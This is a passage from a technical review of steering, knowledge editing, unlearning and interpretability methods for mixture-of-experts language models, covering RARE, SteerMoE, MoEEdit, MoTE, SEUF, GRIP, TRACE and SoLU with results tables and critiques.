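RARE (router-agnostic representation engineering) tries to leave expert selection unchanged. Zhang and colleagues first asked whether a model needs different experts to behave differently. They prefixed coding and translation requests with text meant to make the model decline, then compared the routing probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The prefix changed routing by only 0.01 for coding and 0.03 for translation, while the two kinds of request differed from each other by 0.41.

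Part of this contrast comes from the test's design, because the words measured were the same with and without the prefix, whereas coding and translation requests contain different words. A second test compared two continuations of the same request, one declining it and one carrying it out. In GPT-OSS, the two continuations shared an average of 7.92 of their top eight experts by total routing weight, while refusals of two different requests shared 5.34. In Qwen3-30B the gap was much smaller, at 7.18 against 6.71. These sets summarize whole texts, so they can match even if many individual tokens switch experts. Still, the two tests together support the claim that routing depends more on a query's topic than on how the model responds.

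RARE therefore builds a steering vector $u$ in the usual way, from contrasting examples, and adds only its router-invisible part:

$$h' = h + (I-P)\,u.$$

Zhang and colleagues define this change at the router's input, after normalization. If the vector is instead added to the stream before an RMSNorm, one must first multiply the columns of $R$ by the learned scale $\gamma$. Adding the vector would also change the stream's length, which multiplies all scores by the same factor. This rescaling doesn't change which experts are selected, but it makes their weights more or less even.

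To protect later layers, RARE also runs the unsteered model on the same text and stores its states $h^0$. At each protected layer it replaces the steered state $h'$ with

$$\tilde h = h^0 + (I-P)(h'-h^0),$$

which has exactly the unsteered router scores but keeps the rest of the change. This is a heavy intervention. In Qwen3-30B, it adds vectors at 30 of the 48 layers and corrects the state at 37, and the extra run adds to the cost.

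The researchers tested six models with five ways of building the vector. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by counting how often the model gave the true answer the highest probability. To measure factual change, they took 200 records from CounterFact, each with a false new answer, and counted how often the model ranked it above the original. They also checked whether the model kept the original answer for a neighbouring fact. The table gives averages over the six models. RepE is an older steering method without the projection.

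| Method | True answer preferred (%) | New fact preferred (%) | Neighbouring fact kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0 | 16.8 | 85.0 |
| RepE | 42.2 | 28.8 | 68.8 |
| RARE, difference of averages | 46.5 | 80.4 | 13.8 |
| RARE, discriminant analysis | 55.8 | 94.8 | 39.5 |
| RARE, adjusted for each group's spread | 58.6 | 96.3 | 22.9 |

With the vector in the last row, truthfulness rose in every model, by 12.5 to 23.5 points. The vector came from 200 other TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may reflect the wording of the benchmark's correct answers. The factual result is much less useful than its 96.3 percent success rate implies, because neighbouring facts survived only 22.9 percent of the time. The vector seems mostly to promote the new answer whatever the subject. MEMIT scored 73.7 percent on preserving facts about similar subjects after writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J,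 though the models and scoring differ. Discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same kind vary a lot, preserved more neighbouring facts but had a slightly lower success rate.

It is unclear how much of this comes from holding the routing fixed, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the same vectors without the projection on these two tasks, and RepE builds its vectors differently. Their conclusion that routing shift substantially weakens ordinary steering is based on tests with a different task. They also suggest that shared experts may make DeepSeek-V2-Lite easier to steer without protection, because shared experts run regardless of what the router selects. The results in the table don't support this. RepE raised factual change by 23 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by 25 in Phi-mini, which has no shared experts, and it left DeepSeek's truthfulness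 unchanged.

The model's own selection of experts is also not always worth protecting. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared that selection with alternative sets of experts on correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. The router chose well on tokens the model was confident about, but on harder tokens its choice was rarely among the sets with the lowest loss.

### Steering by selecting experts

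The opposite approach changes the router's scores instead of adding a vector to the state. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used it to make models rely on a supplied document instead of their memory. They gave each model the same questions with and without a document that contained the answer, and recorded how often each expert ran on the words of the question. They then ranked the experts by the difference between the two rates, $\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}$. To steer the model, their method, SteerMoE, raises the scores of experts with a large positive difference to just above the highest score, and lowers the scores of experts with a large negative difference to just below the lowest.

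This is a fairly mild intervention. If the top expert in a layer of Qwen3-30B has a typical weight of 0.42, a newly activated expert with almost the same score gets a weight of about 0.3, and six other experts keep running. The table shows accuracy before and after steering, in percent.

| Test | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict each other (FaithEval) | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
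| Answer missing from document (FaithEval) | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Document states a false fact (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Document states a false fact (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Document states a false fact (MQuAKE) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Ordinary reading test (MCTest) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

The larger models improved on every faithfulness test, while OLMoE gained less and got slightly worse on one. The reading test is a weak check for damage because its answers are in the text, so relying more on the text shouldn't make a model do worse. Questions without a document would show whether steering had made the model worse at answering from memory. The results don't conflict with the finding that routing follows the topic, since Fayyaz and colleagues compared two inputs rather than two responses to the same input.

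Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, steered routing much more strongly. They recorded which expert most often ranked first in each layer for a chosen kind of token, then added 8 to that expert's score in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B. This raised its typical weight from 0.42 to 0.96, giving one expert nearly all the weight. When they routed the colon of a Python type annotation through the experts normally used for colons in clock times, the model wrote digits where it would have written types. Digits rose from 9 to 79 percent of the output, compared with 2 percent when the colon was routed along a random path.

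Topics were harder to impose. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was still below 1 percent. A path for money didn't increase the share of money words. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that writing one digit makes more digits likely, while topic words lack this effect. Steering only the first four tokens produced most of the effect, with digits at 60 percent. The religion experts still raised the probability of religious words at a weight of 0.42, but not at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts.

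The same push can have different effects in other models. OLMoE's selected experts normally have a total weight of about 0.4, and the push of 8 raised this to 0.98. Digit steering failed in OLMoE until Athmaram and colleagues restored the normal total. Digits then rose from 4 to 28 percent, but the steered text was still very unlikely under the unmodified model, at 5.9 nats per token compared with 0.8 for the model's own text.

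Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, nudged the router of Qwen3-30B in proportion to its existing scores:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \lambda\,W_i\,|r_i|.$$

Here $W_i$ is the share of expert $i$'s use that comes from a dominant language such as English, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the nudge. They applied the nudge only to middle layers and to experts that several languages share. Average accuracy on mathematics problems in six other languages rose by 1.9 points when the dominant language was English and by 0.7 when it was Chinese. All the scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 problems per language. If so, the English nudge gained 14 correct answers out of 750, nine of them in Swahili, and the changes in the other languages could easily be chance. Nudging early or late layers made results worse.

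Disabling experts had much clearer effects. When Chen and colleagues disabled the late-layer experts used mainly for French, the share of answers that stayed in French fell from 88.0 to 3.6 percent, while accuracy on French mathematics problems went from 86.4 to 88.0 percent. Disabling the early-layer experts specific to Swahili cut accuracy in Swahili from 54.8 to 6.8 percent. Disabling language-specific experts in the middle layers changed little.

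Expert selection can bring out only what the experts already compute. It suits broad properties such as output format, language or reliance on a document, and it needs no second run of the model. A vector can also add specific new content, such as a false location for a landmark, but RARE's results show that this content easily spreads to other subjects. Selection also can't control shared experts, which keep running when routed ones are switched off. Zhang and colleagues did not test selection on truthfulness or factual change, so their results don't show whether selection or a vector works better on those tasks.

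### What the router's choices reveal

Router choices give researchers something to probe that dense models lack, and the model demonstrably uses them. They also contain a surprising amount of information about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct 32-token passages from the selected experts alone, and it got 91.2 percent of the tokens right. A simpler network got 63.1 percent. Choosing 8 experts from 128 allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in a single layer, or 40 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits.

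Ye and colleagues, however, found that the router-visible part of the state contains little information about token identity in the middle layers. The two results are compatible because token identity reaches the router in the first and last layers, and a decoder can use routing from all layers. The middle layers are the better place to probe for meaning rather than wording. In GPT-OSS-20B, tokens that took the same path through layers 8 to 16 often shared a meaning across languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. Routing can also serve as a signal without being changed. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) feeds it to a detector that determines when a model should recheck its answer.

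### Are experts easier to interpret than dense layers?

Studies disagree about how much experts specialize. Mixtral's developers found little specialization by subject, while OLMoE's found clear patterns, and *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) bases a steering method on experts for particular domains. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether individual neurons inside experts stand for fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense layers. They trained probes on one to 64 neurons to detect 58 concepts in 12 models. Single-neuron probes did much better in MoE models than in dense ones, and the advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts.

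Their procedure favours MoE models, though. For each concept, they kept the best result from any layer of a dense model, but from any expert in any layer of an MoE model. Qwen3-30B has 6,144 experts, so a very good result is more likely to occur by chance. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, which were already partly sorted, whereas a neuron in a dense layer has to process every token. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which is evidence against total size as the explanation, but both problems affect that comparison too.

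Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe hundreds of experts, using the passages in which each expert wrote most strongly to the stream. Most descriptions let a second model recognize the expert's passages with an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The experts seemed to perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. In a test on OLMoE, the described expert was usually among the top eight contributors to a word it was supposed to promote. Herbst and colleagues also report that the router did not select the expert on 80 percent of unrelated prompts. This is weak evidence of specialization, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts and would therefore leave out an average expert 87.5 percent of the time.

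*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) examined what causes the router to select an expert, and its results suggest less specialization. It took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped them by meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one for an expert devoted to a single subject and about 16.6 for random features. Descriptions based on the predictive features scored 0.49 at predicting selection, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on tokens. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because an expert may well have one recognizable task when it writes most strongly and still handle many unrelated features the rest of the time.

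Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that studying experts is an easier way to understand a model. Because the router is linear, similar states must receive similar scores, and specialization reflects how the model arranges its states. Understanding the experts would then be at least as hard as understanding the states. The paper also shows that training a router to spread tokens evenly among experts pushes it to ignore any direction that most states share. If the paper is right, a steering vector along such a direction should change routing little in a model trained this way, even without a projection.

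For interventions, correctly predicting what happens when an expert is removed matters more than describing the expert well. Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert at a time where the model had naturally selected it. On religious topics, removing a religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing a comparable expert did, with a 95 percent interval from 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less. Other experts may compensate for the missing one, as other components do in dense models, so even if an expert's label is accurate, it doesn't show that the model depends on that expert.

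## Editing and unlearning when knowledge is split among experts

ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a matrix that every token passes through. In an MoE layer, a token passes through only a few of many such matrices, and their outputs also influence which experts later layers select. An editing method therefore has to divide a change among several experts without disturbing later routing. Routing also complicates unlearning, because a model can stop giving an answer by sending the question to experts that never held it, while the answer stays stored in the experts that did.

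### Editing several experts together

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, describe three difficulties in applying dense editing methods to MoE models:

- Updating all the experts in a layer at once is very expensive. With 128 experts whose keys have 1,000 numbers each, the exact solution requires inverting a matrix with 128,000 rows and columns.
- The layer's output blends several experts. If an editor changes only one expert, and that expert has a routing weight of 0.25, its own output has to change by four times the amount wanted in the blend.
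- The edit alters the states that reach later routers, which may then select different experts, even for unrelated text.

Each expert has its own output matrix $W_n$, which stores pairs of keys and values as the second feed-forward matrix does in a dense layer. For example $i$, let $k_{i,n}$ be the key in expert $n$, $g_{i,n}$ the expert's routing weight (zero if it doesn't run), and $v_i$ the output wanted from the whole layer. MoEEdit looks for updates $\Delta_n$ that minimize

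$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{E}}\Big\lVert\sum_n g_{i,n}(W_n+\Delta_n)k_{i,n}-v_i\Big\rVert^2+\sum_{i\in\mathcal{P}}\Big\lVert\sum_n g_{i,n}\Delta_n k_{i,n}\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_n\lVert\Delta_n\rVert^2.$$

The first term fits the new outputs on the edited facts $\mathcal{E}$, the second penalizes changes on the preserved examples $\mathcal{P}$, and the third keeps the updates small. With a single expert of weight 1, this is essentially MEMIT's objective. MoEEdit avoids the huge inversion by solving for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, going through the experts several times in random order. Each step only needs a matrix the size of one expert's key. Since the problem is convex, the steps converge to the joint solution.

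### Protecting later routing

Suppose an edit changes the state entering a later router $R$ by $\delta h$. With $g$ for the softmax weights over all experts, the routing weights change by approximately

$$\delta g\approx\big(\mathrm{diag}(g)-gg^{T}\big)\,R\,\delta h.$$

This first-order formula leaves out the jump that occurs when one expert replaces another, but it shows that only the router-visible part of $\delta h$ matters. RARE projects that part away when steering, whereas MoEEdit is designed to make $\delta h$ zero on the preserved examples. For each expert, it collects keys from a large sample of text, finds the directions these keys hardly use, and builds a projection $P_n$ onto those directions. The update is $\Delta_n=\hat\Delta_nP_n$. Since $P_nk\approx0$ for every preserved key $k$, the expert's output on preserved text hardly changes, and neither do the later computations that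 depend on it. The projection also replaces the second term of the objective.

Suppose an expert has one preserved key, $(1,0)$, and an editor wants to change the expert's output for a new fact, with key $(0.6,\,0.8)$, by a vector $d$. Without the projection, the smallest update that does this multiplies $d$ by the row $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which also changes the output for the preserved key by $0.6d$. With the projection, the row becomes $(0,\,1.25)$. The output for the new fact still changes by $d$, because $0.8\times1.25=1$, and the output for the preserved key stays the same. However, the update is larger, and there would be no solution if the new key pointed along $(1,0)$. Nothing restricts the direction of $d$, so the change may well affect the next router on the edited fact itself.

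### Editing results

Gu and colleagues wrote 1,000 false facts from CounterFact into Qwen3-30B in batches of 50. They compared MoEEdit with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change, AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA), and UnKE, a method for editing free text. As before, the last column shows how often the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

| Method | Edited statement (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
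|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 82.4 | 22.8 | 71.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 51.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 |
| UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 |
| MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |

MoEEdit did best at writing the facts and at leaving similar ones unchanged. In GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 95.9 percent on the edited statements but only 44.1 percent on paraphrases, where fine-tuning scored 58.4 percent. The paraphrases may have activated experts that the edit didn't change. Another possible cause is that MoEEdit edited only one layer in this model, compared with five in Qwen3-30B.

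None of the competing methods is a direct adaptation of MEMIT. MoTE, introduced in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It stacks a layer's expert matrices into a three-way array and finds a few main directions along each dimension. The update can use only these directions, so it follows patterns that the experts share. MoTE solves for the update once, at the highest edited layer, and passes scaled versions down to the lower ones.

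Editing 1,000 facts in Qwen3-30B took 77 seconds with MoTE and 477 with MoEEdit, not counting the time to compute the target outputs. A version of MoTE without the shared structure took 82 seconds, so most of the speedup comes from solving only once. The shared structure raised the paraphrase score from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. MoEEdit scored 86.5 percent in the same comparison, well below the 94.1 percent its inventors had reported.

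The two papers also used Jaccard overlap to measure how many of the original experts still ran after editing. The table shows the results for the edited facts in Qwen3-30B.

| Method | Layers 11–20 (%) | Layers 21–30 (%) | Layers 31–40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 23.6 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| MoTE | 59.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| MoEEdit | 86.6 | 88.2 | 89.9 |

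The figures for fine-tuning and full MoEEdit are identical in both papers, so they probably come from a single set of measurements. An overlap of 88 percent means that, on average, about half an expert out of eight changed per token, while 27 percent means that four or five did. The projection explains about 15 points of MoEEdit's advantage over fine-tuning, and the other 45 or so must have another cause, perhaps the smaller weight changes. The overlap was almost the same on facts that Gu and colleagues had not edited, although in theory the projection protects only preserved text.

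Routing overlap is also an imperfect predictor of damage. In GPT-OSS-20B, MoTE had a lower overlap than MoEEdit but protected similar subjects slightly better (81.9 versus 80.9 percent). The projection matters a great deal. Without it, MoTE scored about 50 percent on all three measures in every model, similar to choosing at random between the old and new answers.

### How unlearning can exploit the router

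Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, tested whether existing unlearning methods work on MoE models. They applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, RMU and negative preference optimization, which pushes the probability of unwanted text below its original level. They tested two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two dense ones, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They measured forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and general knowledge with MMLU. The MoE models mostly lost much more general knowledge than the dense ones and forgot less of the hazardous knowledge.

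For gradient ascent, the researchers also varied which weights they trained. Guessing would score 25 percent on both tests.

| Weights trained | Qwen, WMDP (%) | Qwen, MMLU (%) | DeepSeek, WMDP (%) | DeepSeek, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| Routers and experts | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| Experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 34.4 |

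Gradient ascent has no term that protects other knowledge, so some damage is expected. But gradient difference, which does have one, still left Qwen with an MMLU score of only 29.7 percent. Training only the routers lowered the WMDP score to chance without changing any expert weights. The knowledge stored in the experts was therefore still there, and restoring the original routers would have brought it all back.

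Zhuang and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut. Suppose expert A gives an unwanted answer a probability of 0.9 and expert B gives it 0.1. Training can lower the probability by erasing the answer from A or by routing the question to B instead. If the question goes to B, A receives no gradient from it and keeps its knowledge. The forget loss then acts on B, which loses other abilities although it never held the answer. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer originally handled most of the hazardous text. As gradient ascent progressed, the overlap between the experts selected for this text and those selected originally fell steadily, along with the forget loss.

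Freezing the routers doesn't stop unlearning from changing which experts are selected. A router's scores are $Rh$, where $R$ is its weight matrix and $h$ is its input, and training the experts in earlier layers changes $h$ even if $R$ is fixed. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with the unlearning method RMU on Qwen3-30B. Freezing the routers raised the routing overlap on retained text from 43 to 57 percent, but MMLU accuracy was 32 percent, compared with 35 percent without freezing and about 70 percent for the original model.

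### Training a single expert

SEUF, the remedy from Zhuang and colleagues, confines unlearning to one expert in the whole model. It averages each expert's routing weight over a sample of the forget set, selects the expert with the highest average, and trains only that expert and its router. This updates 0.06 percent of the parameters in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. An extra loss term, the anchor, pushes the selected expert's routing weight toward 1 and all others in that layer toward 0, so that the forget set keeps going to that expert.

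Adding SEUF to gradient ascent raised Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score after unlearning from 33.9 to 50.1 percent, at nearly the same WMDP score. Adding it to RMU raised MMLU from 35.6 to 53.5 percent. Training more experts lowered MMLU. At about equal forgetting, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 51.0 percent when one expert was trained, 46.5 percent with six in the same layer, and 25.7 percent with six in different layers. Training the shared experts was also harmful, since they process every token.

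In a test on facts about celebrities, adding the anchor raised MMLU only from 54.4 to 54.9 percent. This makes sense because the layers below the selected expert never change, so the states reaching its router stay the same. The main benefit seems to come from training so few weights.

It is less clear that SEUF finds where the knowledge is stored. With RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, training the selected expert left the WMDP score at 25.4 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for a random expert. But on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training a random expert lowered the score more, to 27.2 percent compared with 28.6 percent for the selected one. If training a random expert can work as well as this, the method may be disrupting the model's access to the knowledge instead of removing it.

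### Constraining the router

GRIP leaves every expert free to change and restricts the routers instead. For each retained text, the scores of the selected experts must stay the same, and no other score may rise above them. If $\Delta R_j$ is the change in expert $j$'s row of the router, then for each retained state $x$

$$\Delta R_j\,x=0\ \text{ if } j \text{ was selected},\qquad \Delta R_j\,x\le\tau_j(x)\ \text{ otherwise},$$

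where $\tau_j(x)$ is the gap between $j$'s score and the lowest selected score. If a layer selects two experts and the scores are 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the first two must stay fixed, the third may rise by up to 0.5 and the fourth by up to 1.5. GRIP enforces this approximately, one batch at a time. A cheaper version first runs unlearning without constraints, then refits each router so that retained texts get their original scores back. Training takes 1.71 times as long with the constraint and 1.21 times as long with the later correction.

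Zhu and colleagues compared these versions on Qwen3-30B with RMU, using the cybersecurity questions from WMDP:

| Method | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | Routing overlap on retained text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26 | 35 | 43 |
| Frozen routers | 26 | 32 | 57 |
| SEUF | 25 | 58 | 89 |
| GRIP, during training | 24 | 65 | 96 |
| GRIP, correction afterwards | 28 | 66 | 99 |

The overlap in the last two rows was measured only on retained text, so the high values don't show that GRIP has closed the shortcut. The router can still move hazardous questions to other experts along directions that retained text doesn't use. Zhu and colleagues argue that its ability to do this is limited because both kinds of text share the same router rows. When they also constrained the routing of the forget set, the WMDP score stayed higher, at 31 percent.

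The frozen-router result is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. A frozen router doesn't change at all, so it satisfies GRIP's constraint perfectly, yet it did far worse than GRIP. This is possibly because GRIP still allows some rerouting of hazardous questions, so the experts need to change less. In that case, GRIP would protect retained text partly by still allowing the rerouting shortcut on text the model should forget.

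### Balancing forgetting and protection for each expert

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, identify another cause of the damage. A text affects an expert's gradient only if some of its tokens reach that expert. For gradient difference, the gradient for expert $n$ is

$$-\,p_n^{f}\,\bar g_n^{f}+\lambda\,p_n^{r}\,\bar g_n^{r},$$

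where $p_n^f$ and $p_n^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, and $\bar g_n^f$ and $\bar g_n^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. An expert used by 20 percent of hazardous tokens but only 2 percent of retained ones gets ten times as much weight on forgetting as on protection when $\lambda=1$. Raising $\lambda$ would correct this, but would also hold back experts that already have enough protection.

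The TRACE method trains only the experts that the forget set uses unusually often. It also gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that reach these experts, so that each expert's weighted use on the retain set is closer to its use on the forget set. The table shows results with general encyclopedia text as the retain set. WMDP scores are averages over the biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP (%) | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU (%) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP (%) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU (%) |
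|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Gradient difference | 25.6 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| SEUF | 26.1 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 45.5 |
| TRACE, selection only | 26.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
| TRACE | 27.1 | 58.2 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from selecting the experts. The extra weighting added 0.9 points of MMLU in Qwen and about two in DeepSeek, and slightly weakened forgetting in both. The weighting mattered more when Xie and colleagues removed the text of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B, using a fan encyclopedia as the retain set. There it raised the score for retain-set knowledge from 55.2 to 66.0, above the original model's 62.5, probably because training on the encyclopedia taught the model new facts.

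Zhuang and colleagues found that training one expert works best, which seems to contradict these results. But they compared different numbers of experts using gradient ascent, which doesn't protect any retained text. Training several experts may do less harm when retained text is protected.

### Erased or only harder to reach

A low WMDP score can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer reaches it. To test for the second possibility, Zhu and colleagues took the hazardous questions whose routing had changed and made the unlearned model use the same experts that the original Qwen3-30B had used for each one. In separate tests, they left the routing alone and either put five worked examples in the prompt or reworded the question.

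| Method | Normal accuracy (%) | Original experts restored (%) | Five examples (%) | Reworded question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| SEUF | 25 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| GRIP, during training | 24 | 27 | 28 | 29 |

Without a constraint, restoring the original experts raised accuracy by 11 points, so some of the knowledge had survived in the bypassed experts. A different prompt recovered about as much, which means recovery doesn't require access to the router. Some of the recovery from worked examples may come from showing a damaged model how to answer multiple-choice questions, rather than from surviving knowledge.

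Further experiments separated the two main differences between SEUF and GRIP, which are how they constrain the router and how many experts they train. With a hard constraint on the router, restoring the original experts raised accuracy by 7 points if training had changed only one expert and by 3 points if it had changed all of them. With a softer penalty, the gains were 8 and 7 points, and training all experts lowered MMLU from 58 to 47 percent. Training all experts therefore appears to remove more knowledge, but only if the routing stays stable.

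The test supports a narrower conclusion than Zhu and colleagues' claim that GRIP erases knowledge from the experts. The restored experts receive states that unlearning has already altered, and RMU is designed to push these states toward a meaningless target. An expert could keep a fact intact and still fail to produce it from such an input. The reported recovery figures apply only to the version of GRIP that acts during training. The version that applies a correction afterward needs its own test, because it allows the shortcut during unlearning and then changes the routers again.

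Zhuang and colleagues found no recovery of the unlearned knowledge after SEUF when they optimized 400 adversarial prompts against DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, they optimized the prompts to make the model begin with a phrase of agreement rather than answer correctly, and they tested facts about celebrities, not hazardous knowledge. The main TRACE experiments measured forgetting and retained ability but not recovery. Repeated sampling and further training would be stricter tests of recovery.

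### Whether splitting knowledge makes removal easier

When knowledge is split among experts, a developer can train only the few that handle a subject, which should limit the damage to the model's other knowledge. TRACE shows that it does, with a loss of only 1.3 to 1.4 points on MMLU. But dense models can do about as well. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B lost only 1.3 points of general knowledge after unlearning with RMU. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is not matched, but it shows no sign of an advantage for MoE models.

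Splitting knowledge among experts also makes its removal harder to verify. In a dense model, a question passes through the same weights before and after unlearning, although unlearning can still hide knowledge by changing the activations. In an MoE model, the knowledge can also survive in experts that the question no longer reaches. Tests of religion experts by Athmaram and colleagues suggest that how often an expert is used is an uncertain guide to whether it stores the knowledge.

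On current evidence, splitting knowledge among experts hinders removal more than it helps, at least when ordinary training determines which expert learns what. Removal might be easier if a model were trained to keep its knowledge of a subject in specific experts that developers could remove.

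## Architectures built to be read and changed, and their price

Developers adopted most of the designs discussed so far to make models faster, cheaper or more capable, and the effects on interventions were accidental. Some researchers have instead designed networks to make units, outputs or stored facts easier to find and change. Making a network easier to read doesn't always make it easier to change, and few of these projects measured both.

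### SoLU and the competition between units

A feed-forward unit is convenient to edit if it responds to one recognizable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by replacing GELU, the usual activation function, with

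$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax scales each unit's input by how large it is relative to the other inputs in the layer. If one unit has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the first unit's output is about 3.8. If all four have an input of 1, each outputs only 0.25. A feature therefore loses most of its strength when it is spread over many units, but keeps it when it has its own unit.

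Used alone, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it removed this penalty in models of up to 50 billion parameters. Some of the researchers themselves then examined neurons for a minute or two each, without knowing which model each came from. In models with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons and 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the largest model, the figures were 42 and 33 percent. They examined 60 neurons from each model, so that gap is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

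The extra LayerNorm also makes the result harder to interpret. It rescales the layer's whole output, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk can regain its size, and superposition may survive in activations too small for the evaluators to notice. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure because a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires weakly. Their experiments covered performance and readability, not editing or steering. Ordinary neurons may also be easier to read without architectural changes than they seemed in 2022. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

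### Activations that preserve order

Oskin also changed the activation function, but to make a unit's weights show which inputs activate it. GELU makes this harder because its output falls as the input rises to about −0.75, and only then starts to rise. Suppose one token gives a unit an input of −3 and another gives it −1. The second token matches the unit's pattern better, yet its activation is −0.16, lower than the first token's −0.004. About 60 percent of the inputs in Oskin's baseline lie in the range where GELU reverses the order like this.

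Sigmoid and softplus are always increasing, so they preserve the order of their inputs. Oskin trained models the size of GPT-2 Small with each. The first two rows of the table show how well a unit's weights identify the tokens that activate it most, where 0 is chance level. The next two rows show how much a simple edit to an existing unit can raise a chosen token's logit, and how much it disturbs the output, measured as KL divergence, at positions where the unit should not act. The last three rows cover a new association installed in a spare unit.

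| Measure | GELU | Sigmoid | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 8 strongest tokens (%) | 58.9 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| Agreement on the 256 strongest tokens (%) | −9.5 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Largest rise in the promoted token's logit | 3.3–3.9 | 6.3–8.4 | 8.7–9.3 |
| Disturbance elsewhere at a rise of 3 | 0.023–0.085 | 0.006–0.041 | 0.003–0.006 |
| Associations installed by a plain edit (%) | 25 | 1 | 0 |
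| Installed with a threshold (%) | 75 | 4 | 1 |
| Installed with a threshold and a correction (%) | 67 | 33 | 27 |

The sigmoid model's agreement is about as high as the measurement allows, since two separate samples of text agree with each other only about 80 percent of the time. Promoting a token also works better in the sigmoid and softplus models. In the baseline, pushing harder eventually stops raising the token's logit and only does more damage, but Oskin found no such limit in the other two models over the range he tested.

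Installing an association is harder because a sigmoid unit outputs ½ even when its input is 0. Suppose a researcher gives a spare unit the value vector $v$, to be written whenever "Needle" occurs. The unit writes roughly $v$ at "Needle" and $\tfrac12v$ at every unrelated token, so it promotes the new answer everywhere. Subtracting $\tfrac12v$ at all positions fixes this, leaving roughly $\tfrac12v$ at "Needle" and nothing elsewhere. Oskin's models have no bias terms that could hold this constant, so he subtracted it from the output weights of other units in the layer whose activity hardly varies.

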